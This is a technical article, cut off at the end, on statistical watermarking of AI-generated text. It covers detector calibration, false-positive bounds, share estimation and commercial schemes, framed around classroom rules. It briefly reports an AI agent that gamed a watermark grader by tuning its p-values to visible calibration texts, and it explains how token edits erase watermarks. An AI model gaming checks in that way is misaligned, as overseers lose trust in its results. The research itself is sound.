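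SynthID failed in another way. The detector in the table computes a learned score with no known distribution for unmarked text, so it needs calibration. After calibration on web text, none of the 1,000 keys was bad on new web text, but all were bad on code, where the average key flagged over a third of the files. With a target false-positive rate of 5 percent, the average key flagged 70 percent of them. Since every key failed on code, unlucky keys cannot explain the result, and the learned score itself must be distributed differently on code than on web pages.

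A simpler detector for the same watermark averages the keyed values of the tokens and compares the result with a normal distribution. With this detector and no calibration, at most 5.1 percent of keys were bad on any collection. Most of SynthID's problem therefore comes from the detector, which a company could change without changing how its model writes. Dao and colleagues could not confirm which detector the companies run.

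Thresholds can also become less reliable as the calibration text gets older. Dao and colleagues calibrated each key on web pages from one year and tested it on pages from later years. The share of bad keys for the green-list scheme, TextSeal and Gumbel-max, which all used one preceding token, rose steadily as the gap between years grew. It rose fastest for the learned SynthID detector. It stayed close to what chance alone would produce for SynthID's simpler detector and for textGrain, OpenAI's watermark, which both use four preceding tokens.

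### A stricter cutoff that needs no calibration

Dao and colleagues propose keeping the theoretical p-value and lowering the threshold from α to α²/4. Their requirement is weaker than conditional validity and comes from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. It allows a few bad keys to exist, as long as a company is very unlikely to draw one. They split the permitted error α into two halves and require that, with probability at least 1 − α/2, the key has an FPR of at most α/2.

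The proof is short. Let F be the FPR of a randomly drawn key when the threshold is α²/4. Because the ordinary guarantee holds on average over keys, the mean of F is at most α²/4. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds a value c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Taking c = α/2 gives

P(F > α/2) ≤ (α²/4) / (α/2) = α/2

So the chance of drawing a key with a false-positive rate above α/2 is at most α/2. Any other key flags a human text with probability at most α/2. Adding these two bounds shows that a human writer's total risk of being falsely flagged is at most α.

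The argument holds for texts of any subject or style, provided that the p-value is valid for every text on average over keys. Dao and colleagues therefore exclude calibrated detectors such as the learned one for SynthID, whose p-values are valid only for texts that resemble the calibration set. The guarantee covers one population of texts at a time, so a company that wants a single key to be good for essays, code and patents at once needs an even lower threshold.

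No looser threshold would work for every scheme. To prove this, Dao and colleagues construct a detector in which a share q of the keys, slightly more than the permitted share of bad ones, produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and q. All other keys produce p-values spread evenly between q and 1. For any one text, the p-value is then uniform over random keys. But the first group's p-values are so low that these keys flag too many texts at any threshold above the proposed one.

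For a target of 1 percent, the new threshold is 0.0025 percent, or 1 in 40,000. On a 300-token essay with γ at 0.5, the test requires 186 green tokens, almost the same as the z > 4 rule that Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended in 2023. For a target of 5 percent, the threshold is 1 in 1,600, and the test requires 179 green tokens on the same essay instead of 165. In the audit, the stricter cutoff left no bad keys on any collection for the schemes it applies to.

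### What the cutoff costs

On long texts the loss of power was usually small. Dao and colleagues had small models write 1,000-token continuations of the first 30 words of web pages. With a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, the stricter cutoff lowered the power of the green-list test from 99.8 to 99.3 percent and that of Gumbel-max from 98.6 to 95.3 percent. GaussMark lost the most, falling from 99.4 to 89.4 percent. Part of the difference between schemes came from the models that wrote the texts. When one Llama model wrote all of them, the loss at 1,000 tokens was small for every scheme.

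These texts were free composition at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a strong watermark. The stricter threshold reduces the power of the test much more for short or weakly marked texts. If 60 percent of tokens are green on average, a 1,000-token text exceeds either threshold at least 99 percent of the time. For a 200-token text, switching to the stricter threshold reduces the power from about 70 percent to about 10 percent.

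Gloaguen and colleagues measured a similar effect in a project on automated watermark design. They had AI agents invent watermarking schemes and submit them to a program that graded each scheme after checking its error rates. One check drew 1,000 keys, tested each on 20,000 texts, and rejected a scheme if significantly more than 5 percent of its keys appeared to exceed the promised false-positive rate. Of the 52 schemes submitted, 23 would have failed without an extra safety margin.

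The agents could guarantee the 5 percent limit, even for the worst possible distribution of errors over keys, by multiplying every p-value by 20. This follows from the same use of Markov's inequality. Gloaguen and colleagues compared this with the smallest multiplier that passed their checks, which was 1.08 or less for all but one of the submitted schemes. With the multiplier of 20, the schemes detected on average 16.3 percentage points fewer of the watermarked texts that another model had paraphrased.

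However, the multipliers are small partly because of the texts used in the check. Half were AI replies without a watermark, and the other half were Wikipedia articles in ten languages. In such a mixture, it matters little whether a key happens to put many tokens from common English phrases on the green list. A detector used only on English essays may need a wider margin.

A designer who knows the calibration texts can tune a scheme to pass on them. An earlier version of the project used a single key and 5,000 human texts that the agents could read. One agent found the fifth-lowest p-value among those texts, 0.0069, set a boundary just below it at 0.0066, and rescaled every p-value under the boundary to 0.001 or less. Only four of the human texts fell below the boundary, so the scheme passed at the 0.1 percent level. If the original p-values were accurate, about 0.7 percent of other human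 texts would fall below the same boundary. Gloaguen and colleagues now keep the test texts and keys secret from the agents.

### Which protection suits a usage rule

Dao and colleagues advise against calibrated detectors wherever false accusations do serious harm. Their evidence strongly supports this advice for a company whose detector must handle any text that anyone uploads, since no calibration set resembles all of it. But a teacher knows the assignment, the length and roughly who is writing, and can calibrate on texts of that kind.

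This kind of calibration also solves the fixed-key problem. Xie and colleagues score the calibration essays and the new essay with the same key. If that key colours 15 of the 20 tokens in the exam question green, every essay that quotes the question gains the same five green tokens, and their ranking does not change. The conformal p-value is valid for any fixed key, because its proof assumes only that the essays are exchangeable. The same effect appears on a large scale in web text, where the share of bad keys fell from 9.6 to 0.1 percent.

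The remaining danger is that the texts being tested differ from those used for calibration. A teacher who calibrates on argumentative essays and then assigns a lab report with blocks of code would repeat the audit's worst case on a small scale. Calibrating on old essays is a subtler risk, since students' prose may change over the years, just as web pages do. The audit suggests recalibrating for each type of assignment and preferring a watermark with a longer context and a simple score.

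Calibration essays are still needed with the stricter cutoff, because its proof assumes that the text is independent of the key. A student who has a watermarked model correct an essay hands in a text that depends on the key. If the company had drawn another key, the model would have chosen other words to match it. The average FPR over keys, with FPR now meaning the share of compliant texts flagged, is then no longer guaranteed to be at most α²/4, and without that limit the proof cannot apply Markov's inequality. This is an inference from the theorem, since Dao and colleagues do not consider permitted AI help. The cutoff therefore protects people who write entirely by themselves, but guarantees nothing to those who use AI within the rules.

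In the earlier example, the rule lets the model supply a tenth of the tokens. With a target false-positive rate of 5 percent, the stricter cutoff would flag about 4 percent of compliant texts at 400 tokens, compared with 45 percent under the ordinary cutoff. At 1,600 tokens, the stricter cutoff would flag 43 percent. Compliant texts can be longer before the stricter cutoff flags them, but it will still flag them if they are long enough.

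In practice, permitted help is also a larger problem than the choice of key. On most collections, fewer than one in seven green-list keys flagged more than 1.5 times the promised share of human texts. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, permitted grammar correction led to about five times the promised share being flagged. A teacher who could use only one of the two protections would do better to calibrate.

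The test could also combine the two methods by flagging an essay only if its conformal p-value is at most 0.05 and its watermark p-value is at most α²/4. Adding a condition can never increase the number of flags, so calibration still protects compliant AI users while the calibration essays remain representative, and the theorem still protects students who use no AI even if those essays go out of date. With a target of 5 percent, a 300-token essay would need at least 179 green tokens to be flagged, however low the calibrated cutoff. An essay written by the model with 70 percent of its tokens green has about 210 and would almost always reach 179. A lightly polished essay with 170 would not be flagged, even if it broke the rule.

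## Tests built for texts that are part human and part machine

A teacher might not need a collection of compliant essays if the guideline capped the share of an essay's tokens that a language model may supply, for example at 10 percent. The null hypothesis would then be ε ≤ ε₀, where ε is the machine-written share and ε₀ is the limit. The FPR would be the share of texts within the limit that the test flags.

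Such a limit is hard to check because the teacher knows neither ε nor μ, the chance that a token chosen by the model is green. The expected green share, γ + ε(μ − γ), rises steadily with ε, but it also depends on μ.

### Two essays with the same green count

Suppose γ is 0.5 and two students, Ana and Ben, each hand in 400 tokens. The model supplied a fifth of Ana's essay and had many words to choose from, so μ was 0.88. It supplied two fifths of Ben's but had less choice, so μ was 0.69. Ana's expected green share is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.38 and Ben's is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.19. Both come to 0.576, or about 230 green tokens. A policy that allows up to 30 percent model text would permit Ana's essay and forbid Ben's, but the detector cannot distinguish them. Longer essays would not help, since they would only make the estimate of the same green share more precise.

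In their 2025 study of watermark proportions, Li and colleagues prove that ε is not identifiable from green and red lists, meaning that different values of ε can produce exactly the same distribution of data. Statistical software will still return an answer. One common method finds the values of ε and μ that best fit the data and breaks ties with a tiny penalty on large values. The formula that Li and colleagues derive for this method gives an ε of about 0.38 and a μ of about 0.70 for both students. The penalty determines that answer, and the essays affect it only through their green count.

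A detector could try to estimate μ by running a similar model over the text. *TextSeal*, by Sander and colleagues, does something similar, using a small auxiliary model to estimate the entropy at each position so that the detector can give predictable tokens less weight. For a limit on ε, the estimate would be rough because the detector does not have the student's prompt. If the prompt contained a finished draft and a request to correct the grammar, nearly every word was certain, even where many words would seem possible based on the final essay alone.

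### A cutoff that assumes the strongest mark

The teacher can still control the FPR by assuming the highest possible μ, which is 0.88 when δ = 2. The chance of a green token can be higher than this at a single step, but its average over random splits of the vocabulary cannot, because a split that favours green raises the chance by less than an equally uneven split that favours red lowers it.

With ε₀ = 0.1 and 400 tokens, an essay exactly at the limit is expected to have 215 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 10. A cutoff of about 232, which is 1.645 standard deviations higher, flags 5 percent of such essays. A smaller machine-written share or a lower μ reduces the chance of a flag, so the false positive rate is at most about 5 percent for every essay within the limit.

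The drawback is low power whenever the real μ is below the assumed one. The table gives the machine-written share at which the test flags half of the essays.

| Real μ | 400 tokens | 1,600 tokens | Unlimited length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 40% | 29% | 19% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 59% | 38% |
| 0.55 | Never | Never | 76% |

At a μ of 0.7, a student could let the model write nearly four times the permitted share and still have an even chance of passing with a 400-token essay. The last column shows that longer texts only partly solve the problem. The test cannot catch a share below ε₀(0.88 − γ)/(μ − γ) at any length, because a compliant essay with the strongest possible mark could have the same green count. Calibrating the test on compliant essays avoids having to guess the strength of the mark.

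### Tests that use the whole distribution of scores

The usual Gumbel-max test adds up one score per token, which discards much of the information in the keyed numbers r. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) proposes a test that compares the whole distribution of these numbers with the one expected from human writing. Li, Ruan and colleagues designed it for machine text that a person has edited, where many tokens no longer carry the watermark.

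Their test converts each token's r into a p-value, 1 − r. In human text, about 1 percent of tokens have a p-value of 0.01 or less, 10 percent have one of 0.1 or less, and so on. The test searches the possible cutoffs for the one with the most surprising excess of small p-values. For example, 400 human tokens should include about 4 with p-values of 0.01 or less. If a text has 14, the excess is 5 standard deviations, even if the other tokens look ordinary. Those ordinary tokens would dilute the signal in a test that sums over all tokens.

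In one version of the test, the final score is half the square of this largest excess. The threshold comes from simulations of unmarked text, which account for the search over cutoffs. The method is called a truncated goodness-of-fit test because it leaves out the smallest p-values, since one or two of them could otherwise decide the result.

In theory, the new test has a large advantage when marked tokens are rare and the model had little choice of token. Li and colleagues assume that the share of marked tokens shrinks with text length n as n^(−p), and that the model's uncertainty at each step, defined as one minus the probability of the likeliest token, shrinks as n^(−q). Detection is possible if q + 2p < 1 and impossible if q + 2p > 1. The new test works whenever detection is possible, whereas nearly all tests that add up scores need q + p < 1/2.

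In a text of 10,000 tokens with q = 0.4, the most likely token has a probability of about 97.5 percent at each step. The boundary is then at a marked share of about 6 percent for the new test and 40 percent for sum-based tests. These percentages are only a rough guide because the theorems describe the limit as texts grow longer, but simulations at this length closely matched both boundaries.

The experiments with real models used 1,000 news-like prompts and 400-token continuations, with a false positive rate of 1 percent on human text. At a temperature of 0.1, where the mark is very weak, the best existing test missed about 60 percent of the unedited machine texts, and the best version of the new test missed about 30 percent. At 0.7, nearly all the tests missed only about 1 percent after roughly 50 tokens, and under random edits the usual sum did slightly better than the others. When OPT-1.3B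 recited or wrote poems, the new test still detected the mark after random substitutions had replaced nearly 40 percent of the tokens.

The null hypothesis of this test is that no watermark survives anywhere in the text (ε = 0), not that AI use stayed within a limit. A test that is better at finding faint marks will therefore also flag more students who stayed within a 10 percent limit. A teacher could still use its score instead of the watermark p-value to rank a new essay among compliant ones. Whether that would catch more violations depends on how the score distributions for forbidden and permitted help differ in shape, which an experiment on edited machine text cannot show.

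### Why green lists gain nothing, and what repetition adds

He and colleagues tried eight goodness-of-fit tests on three watermarks but left out green and red lists, because the tests reduce to the ordinary green count for them. Each token is either green or red, so the green share describes the whole distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected distributions, gives the distance between the green share and γ. The chi-squared test gives z². For the essay with 170 green tokens out of 300, the gap is 0.067 and chi-squared is 5.33, the square of its z-score of 2.31.

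Some gains were large for the watermarks with richer scores. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts that the tests missed at a temperature of 0.3 and 400 tokens, averaged over three models. The inverse transform watermark uses a keyed random number to pick a token from a shuffled vocabulary.

| Watermark | Best sum-based test | Anderson–Darling | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 15.1% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
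| Inverse transform | 27.1% | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| SynthID | 44.4% | 24.5% | 10.4% |

Much of this gain comes from repetition. At low temperatures the models often repeated whole phrases, so the distribution rose in steps instead of a smooth curve, and goodness-of-fit tests can detect this difference. When He and colleagues removed the repeated values, the goodness-of-fit tests lost some power and did about as well as the sum-based tests.

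This makes the results less useful for judging students, who also repeat themselves. On 1,000 human-written web texts, the tests flagged between 0.4 and 1.5 percent, close to the target of 1 percent. But an essay with a long list or a refrain could look irregular even if no AI was used. Several of the tests also react to departures from the expected distribution in either direction. In an example from OPT-1.3B, the distribution departed in one direction at a temperature of 0.1 and in the other at 1.0. A teacher who wants evidence that a text was generated with the watermark key should score repeated text only once and check that the scores are higher than expected, not just unusual.

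### Estimating the share from low scores

Li and colleagues show in the proportion study that, with Gumbel-max, the machine-written share of a text can be identified from the tokens with low scores. An unmarked token has an r below 0.1 a tenth of the time. If the model chose between two equally likely tokens, it took the one with the higher r, so the chosen token's r is below 0.1 only if both tokens' were, which happens one time in a hundred. Low scores therefore come mostly from unmarked tokens, and counting them shows how many unmarked tokens the text contains.

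The simplest estimate is

ε̂ = 1 − (share of tokens with r ≤ x) / x

for some small x. In 400 unmarked tokens, about 40 should have an r below 0.1. If only 30 do, the estimate is 1 − 30/40, or 25 percent. Its standard error is about 13 percentage points, so an essay of this length cannot show whether a student kept to 10 percent.

The same idea gives a test of the limit that does not require μ. If at most 10 percent of an essay's 400 tokens are marked, it should have at least 36 low scores on average, whatever the marked tokens look like. Flagging essays with 26 or fewer low scores keeps the FPR below 5 percent. Even if marked tokens never had low scores, the test would catch half of the violations only when the machine-written share reached about 34 percent. At 10,000 tokens, about 15 percent would be enough. Unlike the green-list cutoff, this cutoff keeps approaching the limit as texts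 grow longer, provided that marked tokens rarely have low scores.

That condition fails for grammar correction. The proof of identifiability requires only that no token had a probability of 1, but a token with a probability of 0.99 causes nearly the same problem. Its r falls below 0.1 about 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for an unmarked token. If every token of a corrected essay were like this, the simple estimate of the machine-written share would be about 3 percent, even though the model had produced the whole text. A smaller x helps in principle, but to halve the rate of low scores relative to unmarked text, x would have to be around 10^−30, and no essay is long enough to measure a rate that small.

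Li and colleagues improve on the simple estimate by using fully watermarked text from a comparable open model to learn how the scores of marked tokens are typically distributed. The estimator can then use all the scores and give more weight to the informative ones. In simulations with a million scores, this reduced the average error in the hardest setting from 2.1 percentage points to 0.11.

They then generated 500 tokens from each of 500 news-like documents, switching the watermark on at random for a chosen share of the tokens. With OPT-1.3B and Gumbel-max, the average error was 0.4 points at a temperature of 1.0 and 3.9 points at 0.7. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the errors at those temperatures were 0.4 and 7.5 points. The classroom experiments use a temperature of 0.7, and an error of 7.5 points is too large to enforce a 10 percent limit.

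These averages also describe large amounts of text. On a single 500-token essay, sampling noise alone makes an error as small as 0.4 points unachievable. Editing sometimes increased the error, which for OPT-1.3B's text averaged 0.1 points after random substitutions but 6.6 after deletions. The estimator is therefore better suited to estimating how much marked text a whole collection contains than to judging one student.

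### Searching for marked passages

If a student pastes one machine-written paragraph into a long essay, the rest of the essay dilutes its effect on the whole-text score. In an essay of 1,600 tokens where the model wrote one passage of 128, with μ at 0.88, the passage adds about 49 green tokens to an expected 800, for a z-score of 2.4. The passage tested alone has about 113 green tokens instead of an expected 64, for a z-score of 8.6.

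The location of the machine-written passage is unknown, so the detector has to search for it, and each additional place it tests adds another chance of a false alarm. *TextSeal* limits the search to windows of 64, 128, 256 tokens and so on, each overlapping the next by half. A 1,600-token essay has 91 such windows. Testing each at a threshold of 0.05 would produce between four and five false alarms on average in an essay by a student who used no AI.

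The remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows. The detector in *TextSeal* also tests the whole text and looks for combinations of several passages, so it multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by another 3. In the example, the passage still has a p-value below 10^−15 after both corrections. Combinations need a larger correction. For three separate passages among 91 windows, the detector multiplies by the number of possible triples, 121,485, and by another 5 because it tries every number of passages from one to five.

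Sander and colleagues tested the method by inserting 400 watermarked tokens into Wikipedia text. The whole-text test no longer reached a p-value of 0.01 once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. The search still gave a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, where the watermarked part was 3.3 percent of the document. It also worked in 8,000-token documents with the 400 tokens split into three pieces. With five pieces of 80 tokens each, the evidence in each piece was too weak to remain significant after the correction.

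Other methods don't use fixed windows. Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025), in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, treat a watermarked passage as a stretch where the average score rises and then returns to its usual level. Their algorithm, WISER, can find several such stretches, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Its guarantees assume that every watermarked token has an expected score at least a fixed amount above normal. Text that a model composes freely may come close to meeting this assumption, but a passage in which it only corrects the grammar does not.

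Identifying single words from the model is much harder than finding passages. If a tenth of an essay comes from the model, with μ at 0.88 and γ at 0.5, a green token has only a 16 percent chance of being the model's. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for Gumbel-max watermarks in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*. They prove that finding even some marked tokens with few mistakes is strictly harder than detecting that a text has a mark, and that methods that judge each token by its own score cannot reliably label every token. This impossibility result doesn't cover methods that also look at neighbouring tokens, which is why searching for passages can succeed.

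*TextSeal* can nevertheless highlight individual sentences. Once the corrected test has flagged a document, the software marks every place where a moving average of the scores is high. It applies no further correction at this step, so a teacher should not treat a highlighted sentence as if a separate test had flagged it.

The guarantee also covers only documents without any machine-written text. If the guideline allows 10 percent, the search is good at finding a 160-token passage in a 1,600-token essay, even though that passage is permitted. Localisation is better suited to rules about where AI may be used than to rules about how much. Suppose a guideline lets students use AI for the methods section of a report but bans it from the discussion. The teacher can test the discussion alone, with the ordinary null hypothesis that it was written without the watermark key. No correction for searching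 is needed, because the rule fixed the section in advance.

### What a share of words leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of ε would often miss what a guideline is meant to forbid. A student could ask the model for a thesis, three supporting arguments and the best reply to an objection, then write the essay without copying a sentence, and the machine-written share would be zero. Another student could copy only a 30-word thesis into a 300-word essay and be exactly at a 10 percent limit, even though the central idea came from the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the proportion study that 10 percent of a text may be critical in one context and matter little in another, and they suggest that future estimates account for the meaning of the words.

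The limit can also be too strict. Read literally, it forbids students from having a model correct the grammar of a whole essay, because every token then comes from the model. Many teachers would permit such corrections. To allow them, the guideline would have to count only the words that the model changed, and checking that requires the student's draft.

The surviving watermark can also understate the share of words the model wrote, because each edit spoils the scores of the tokens that follow. If the watermark depends on the preceding four tokens, a student can erase it from a fully machine-written essay by replacing every fifth token. A detector would then estimate the model's share as zero, although the model wrote 80 percent of the text.

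A numerical limit makes most sense where the wording itself matters, for example when a publisher wants most of a text to be in the author's own words. Even then, the detector works only if the texts are long, the watermark has more than two possible scores per token, and authors do not edit the machine's sentences much.

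## Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT: checking a rule when each company holds its own key

In the experiments described so far, researchers ran open models and held the keys themselves. A teacher in late 2026 faces commercial chatbots, and each company keeps its key secret and decides who may use its detector. That alone makes some rules unenforceable, even though a teacher could enforce them in a simulation.

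### The watermarks in commercial use

Google marks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Claude's text carries a version of the same scheme, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Both replace the green list with a tournament between candidate words.

In the simplest tournament, the software draws two candidate words from the model's probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine whether each possible word gets a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a random draw settles ties. If the model has many good options, the winner has a 1 with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 in text written without the key. The probability falls to 0.625 if the model has only two equally likely options, and to 0.5 if it has only one.

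The full scheme uses several keys and one round for each. With three keys, eight candidates become four, then two, then one. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains that the simpler SynthID detector averages the 0s and 1s over the text. A green list with a fixed δ makes green words more likely and red ones less likely. In the tournament, each word keeps its original probability on average over random keys, and a word the model would almost never choose seldom becomes a candidate.

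OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, also adds a statistical signal to word choices. Its thresholds held up well over time in the audit of 1,000 keys. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that textGrain matched or outperformed SynthID in OpenAI's own comparisons, although the company gave no figures.

The companies mark different text. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, which apply worldwide, including when customers use the models through other companies' cloud services. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a user changes the temperature or similar settings. OpenAI began its rollout in October and marks eligible ChatGPT text only in the European Union, but customers who use its models through the API can turn the mark on anywhere. ChatGPT text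 in an American classroom is therefore normally unmarked and adds almost nothing to the test's overall power.

### The European marking duty

Google had tested SynthID-Text on live Gemini traffic by 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their text watermarks in 2026 to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to label generated content with a machine-readable mark that makes it detectable as artificial. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2026. Existing systems have until the end of that year to comply, according to AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026).

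A Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out how companies can meet the duty. OpenAI announced its support for the Code in June 2026. Anthropic signed in July and reports about 190 signatories in total.

The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user provided. Many teachers draw a similar line. But a company that watermarks at the model level, as Anthropic does, marks all its text by the same method, and the strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model had.

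In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) published a study that turned the legal requirements for marking text into five criteria. Effectiveness is how well a technique can tell AI-generated text from human text. Robustness is how mature the technique is and how well it survives editing. Reliability is how consistently it works across kinds of text and how hard the mark is to forge. Accessibility is how easily people can check a text and interpret the result correctly. Interoperability is how feasible it is to use one detection method for all companies.

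None of the five criteria covers how much AI help a text received, so a watermark could satisfy all five and still not help a teacher who allows some AI help and forbids the rest.

Goedecke, a blogger, reads Commitment 2 of the Code as eventually requiring companies to offer free detection to every EU citizen. Anthropic currently limits its detection service to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and describes this as consistent with its commitments under the Code.

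### Proofreading and translation with Claude

Anthropic states that the watermark applies only to words that Claude chooses. If a student asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, just the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected. A translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chooses every word. The table applies this to two possible rules.

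| What Claude did | Mark to expect | Allowed under "proofreading only"? | Allowed under "translation only"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected the grammar | Faint or none | Yes | No |
| Translated the student's own draft | Strong | No | Yes |
| Wrote the essay | Strong | No | No |

The proofreading rule suits a watermark test because proofreading leaves a weaker watermark than the help the rule forbids. Anthropic's account does not include a figure for the difference. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, which used other models and a different watermark, a quarter of grammar-corrected essays had p-values below 0.05, so whether corrections are "too few to detect" depends on the threshold as well as their number.

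The size of the gap may also depend on which tokens the software checks for repetition. SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the same preceding tokens have already occurred. Desyatirikov built a version that also counts tokens in the user's prompt, and showed that it leaves copied passages unmarked. This matters for proofreading because the student's draft is in the prompt.

Suppose a model changes "since" to "for" in the sentence "She have lived in this town since ten years", where each word is one token and the watermark depends on the four preceding tokens. The four words before "for", "lived in this town", already appear in the draft, so "for" carries no mark. The next word, "ten", follows a new sequence and can be marked, but almost no other word was likely there. An isolated correction like this would therefore leave practically no evidence. If the model instead rewrote the whole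 sentence, most of the words would follow new sequences and could carry the mark.

If Claude works this way, permitted proofreading should leave an even fainter watermark than in Xie and colleagues' simulation, and the test should distinguish it from forbidden writing more easily. Desyatirikov's results on Claude are consistent with this design but do not establish it. A teacher with access to the detector could check by having Claude correct some old essays and running the detector on the corrected versions.

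A rule that permits translation is much harder to check because compliant essays already have strong watermarks, as they do under a rule that permits polishing transitions. A translation might have a somewhat weaker watermark than free composition because the original sentence limits the choice of words. If their average watermark strengths differ by half a standard deviation, a test with a 5 percent false positive rate catches about 13 percent of the essays that Claude wrote, compared with 5 percent if the averages are the same.

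If the rule permits translation but not proofreading, the test ranks these two uses in the wrong order. A student who wrote in English and had Claude fix the commas has broken the rule, but the essay's watermark is weaker than that of any compliant translation.

A better way to check a translation rule is to ask for the draft in the original language. The student should have written that draft alone, so the teacher can test it under the ordinary null hypothesis that the text is independent of the key, without collecting any compliant translations. Testing the draft also helps when the student has used two companies' models. If ChatGPT writes an essay and Claude translates it, the translation has Claude's watermark and little or nothing of OpenAI's, so a test of the translation would miss ChatGPT's involvement.

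Axios warns in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that communications teams could end up with an AI signature on press releases that people drafted and Claude only cleaned up or translated. A publisher that accepts AI translation but bans AI writing therefore cannot enforce the ban by checking the finished text for a watermark.

### Who can run a detector, and what it returns

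Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview. Educational organisations must apply for access, so a university could probably get it more easily than a single teacher. Some businesses can also use the detector to check their own Claude output. OpenAI grants access to its detector case by case to approved researchers and expert organisations, and keeps it off the public web because it may miss watermarks or produce false positives.

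Google's public check in Gemini accepts images, video and audio but not pasted text, according to Vappingo, a company that sells editing services. Google has also released detection software for SynthID-Text, but the software can't test Gemini's output without Gemini's keys.

| Company | Which text carries the mark | Who can test text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of 19 Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and selected businesses | Whether a mark is found; the help page mentions no score |
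| Google | Gemini's text | No public check for pasted text | The open software returns watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and other text if a customer opts in | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Whether a mark is found |

In OpenAI's published tests, as Rijo reports, such a detector identified about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token passages, with a target false-positive rate of 1 percent on text without the mark. Detection rates were substantially lower in mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. These figures are for text that the model generated. They do not measure how often the detector would find a mark in a student's essay after permitted corrections, which is what a teacher needs to know.

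### Calibrating a yes-or-no answer

The conformal p-value ranks an essay's score among those of compliant essays, so it works best when the score is detailed. If a detector returns only yes or no, all the essays it flags are tied. The formula remains valid because it counts ties in the student's favour, but the teacher can use only the cutoff that the company has already chosen.

A teacher might have 99 compliant essays, all proofread by Claude. If the detector finds a mark in 3 of them and in a new essay, the new essay's conformal p-value is (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04, and a test at the 0.05 level flags it. If the detector instead finds a mark in 12 of the 99, the p-value is 0.13, and the teacher can't flag any essay, even one that Claude wrote entirely. The test can flag an essay only if the detector finds a mark in at most 4 of the 99.

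A strict detector may meet this condition under a proofreading rule, but it almost certainly won't under a translation rule, because nearly all the compliant essays should test positive. The "uncertain" answer in Google's open software would help a little by adding a third level to the ranking.

For long essays, a teacher could get around the problem by cutting a 1,600-token essay into eight 200-token passages, submitting each separately, and using the number flagged as the score. At the detection rates OpenAI reports for psychology, a fully generated essay would have an average of about 6.4 flagged passages, and an essay written without the key would have 0.08. Proofread essays should fall between the two, probably near the low end. The teacher would have to divide the calibration essays in the same way. The rank argument holds for any score, so this count is as valid as a p-value, but it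 is less precise and needs eight requests per essay.

### Testing one essay against several keys

A teacher who does not know which chatbot a student used has to try each company's detector. Start with a complete ban on AI, and let K be the number of keys. Each test at a threshold α has a probability of 1 − α of clearing a student who used no AI. Because the companies choose their keys independently, the probability that at least one test flags the student is

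1 − (1 − α)^K

If each key is tested separately at α = 0.05 and the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a student who followed the policy is about 14 percent for three keys and 40 percent for ten. The chance rises because each additional test can produce a false positive.

The Bonferroni correction, which also corrects for searching many passages of one essay, solves this problem. The teacher multiplies the smallest p-value by K and compares the result with α, which is the same as running each test at α/K. The probability of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the K tests' false-positive rates, so it is at most K × α/K = α, even if the tests are not independent.

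Suppose an essay has watermark p-values of 0.012 with Anthropic's key, 0.40 with Google's and 0.71 with OpenAI's. The corrected value is 3 × 0.012 = 0.036, which is below 0.05. If the teacher had also tried two more companies' keys, it would be 0.06, and the essay would pass. The teacher therefore has to choose the keys before seeing any results and count every key tried, including those that showed no watermark.

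The correction makes violations harder to catch. The last column below assumes that the student used one of the watermarked models and that the essay's expected z-score is 3 with the right key and 0 with the others.

| Keys tested | FPR without correction | FPR with correction | Power with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 91% |
| 3 | 14% | at most 5% | 81% |
| 10 | 40% | at most 5% | 66% |

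The loss is modest, and would be negligible for an essay with a z-score of 8. The bigger problem is getting access to the p-values that the correction needs. If three companies each return only a yes or no at a target false positive rate of 1 percent, the combined rate is about 3 percent, and the teacher can lower it only by asking the companies to apply a stricter threshold.

If the rule permits proofreading, the teacher needs a calibration set for each key, made by having the corresponding model correct the same old essays. The teacher multiplies the smallest of the K conformal p-values by K. A compliant student who used Claude has at most an α/K chance of getting a p-value of α/K or less from Anthropic's detector. The chance should be smaller still with each of the other detectors, because the student's essay lacks that detector's watermark, while the calibration essays may have it.

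The sum is again at most α. But the lowest possible conformal p-value must now be at most α/K, so with three keys and α = 0.05 the teacher needs at least 59 corrected essays per key instead of 19.

This differs from the earlier case of two Claude-like models that shared a key, where the teacher could flag an essay only if both conformal p-values were low. When each company has its own key, Google's detector can't detect a violation with Claude, so requiring low p-values with every key would catch almost nobody.

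### One mark for all companies

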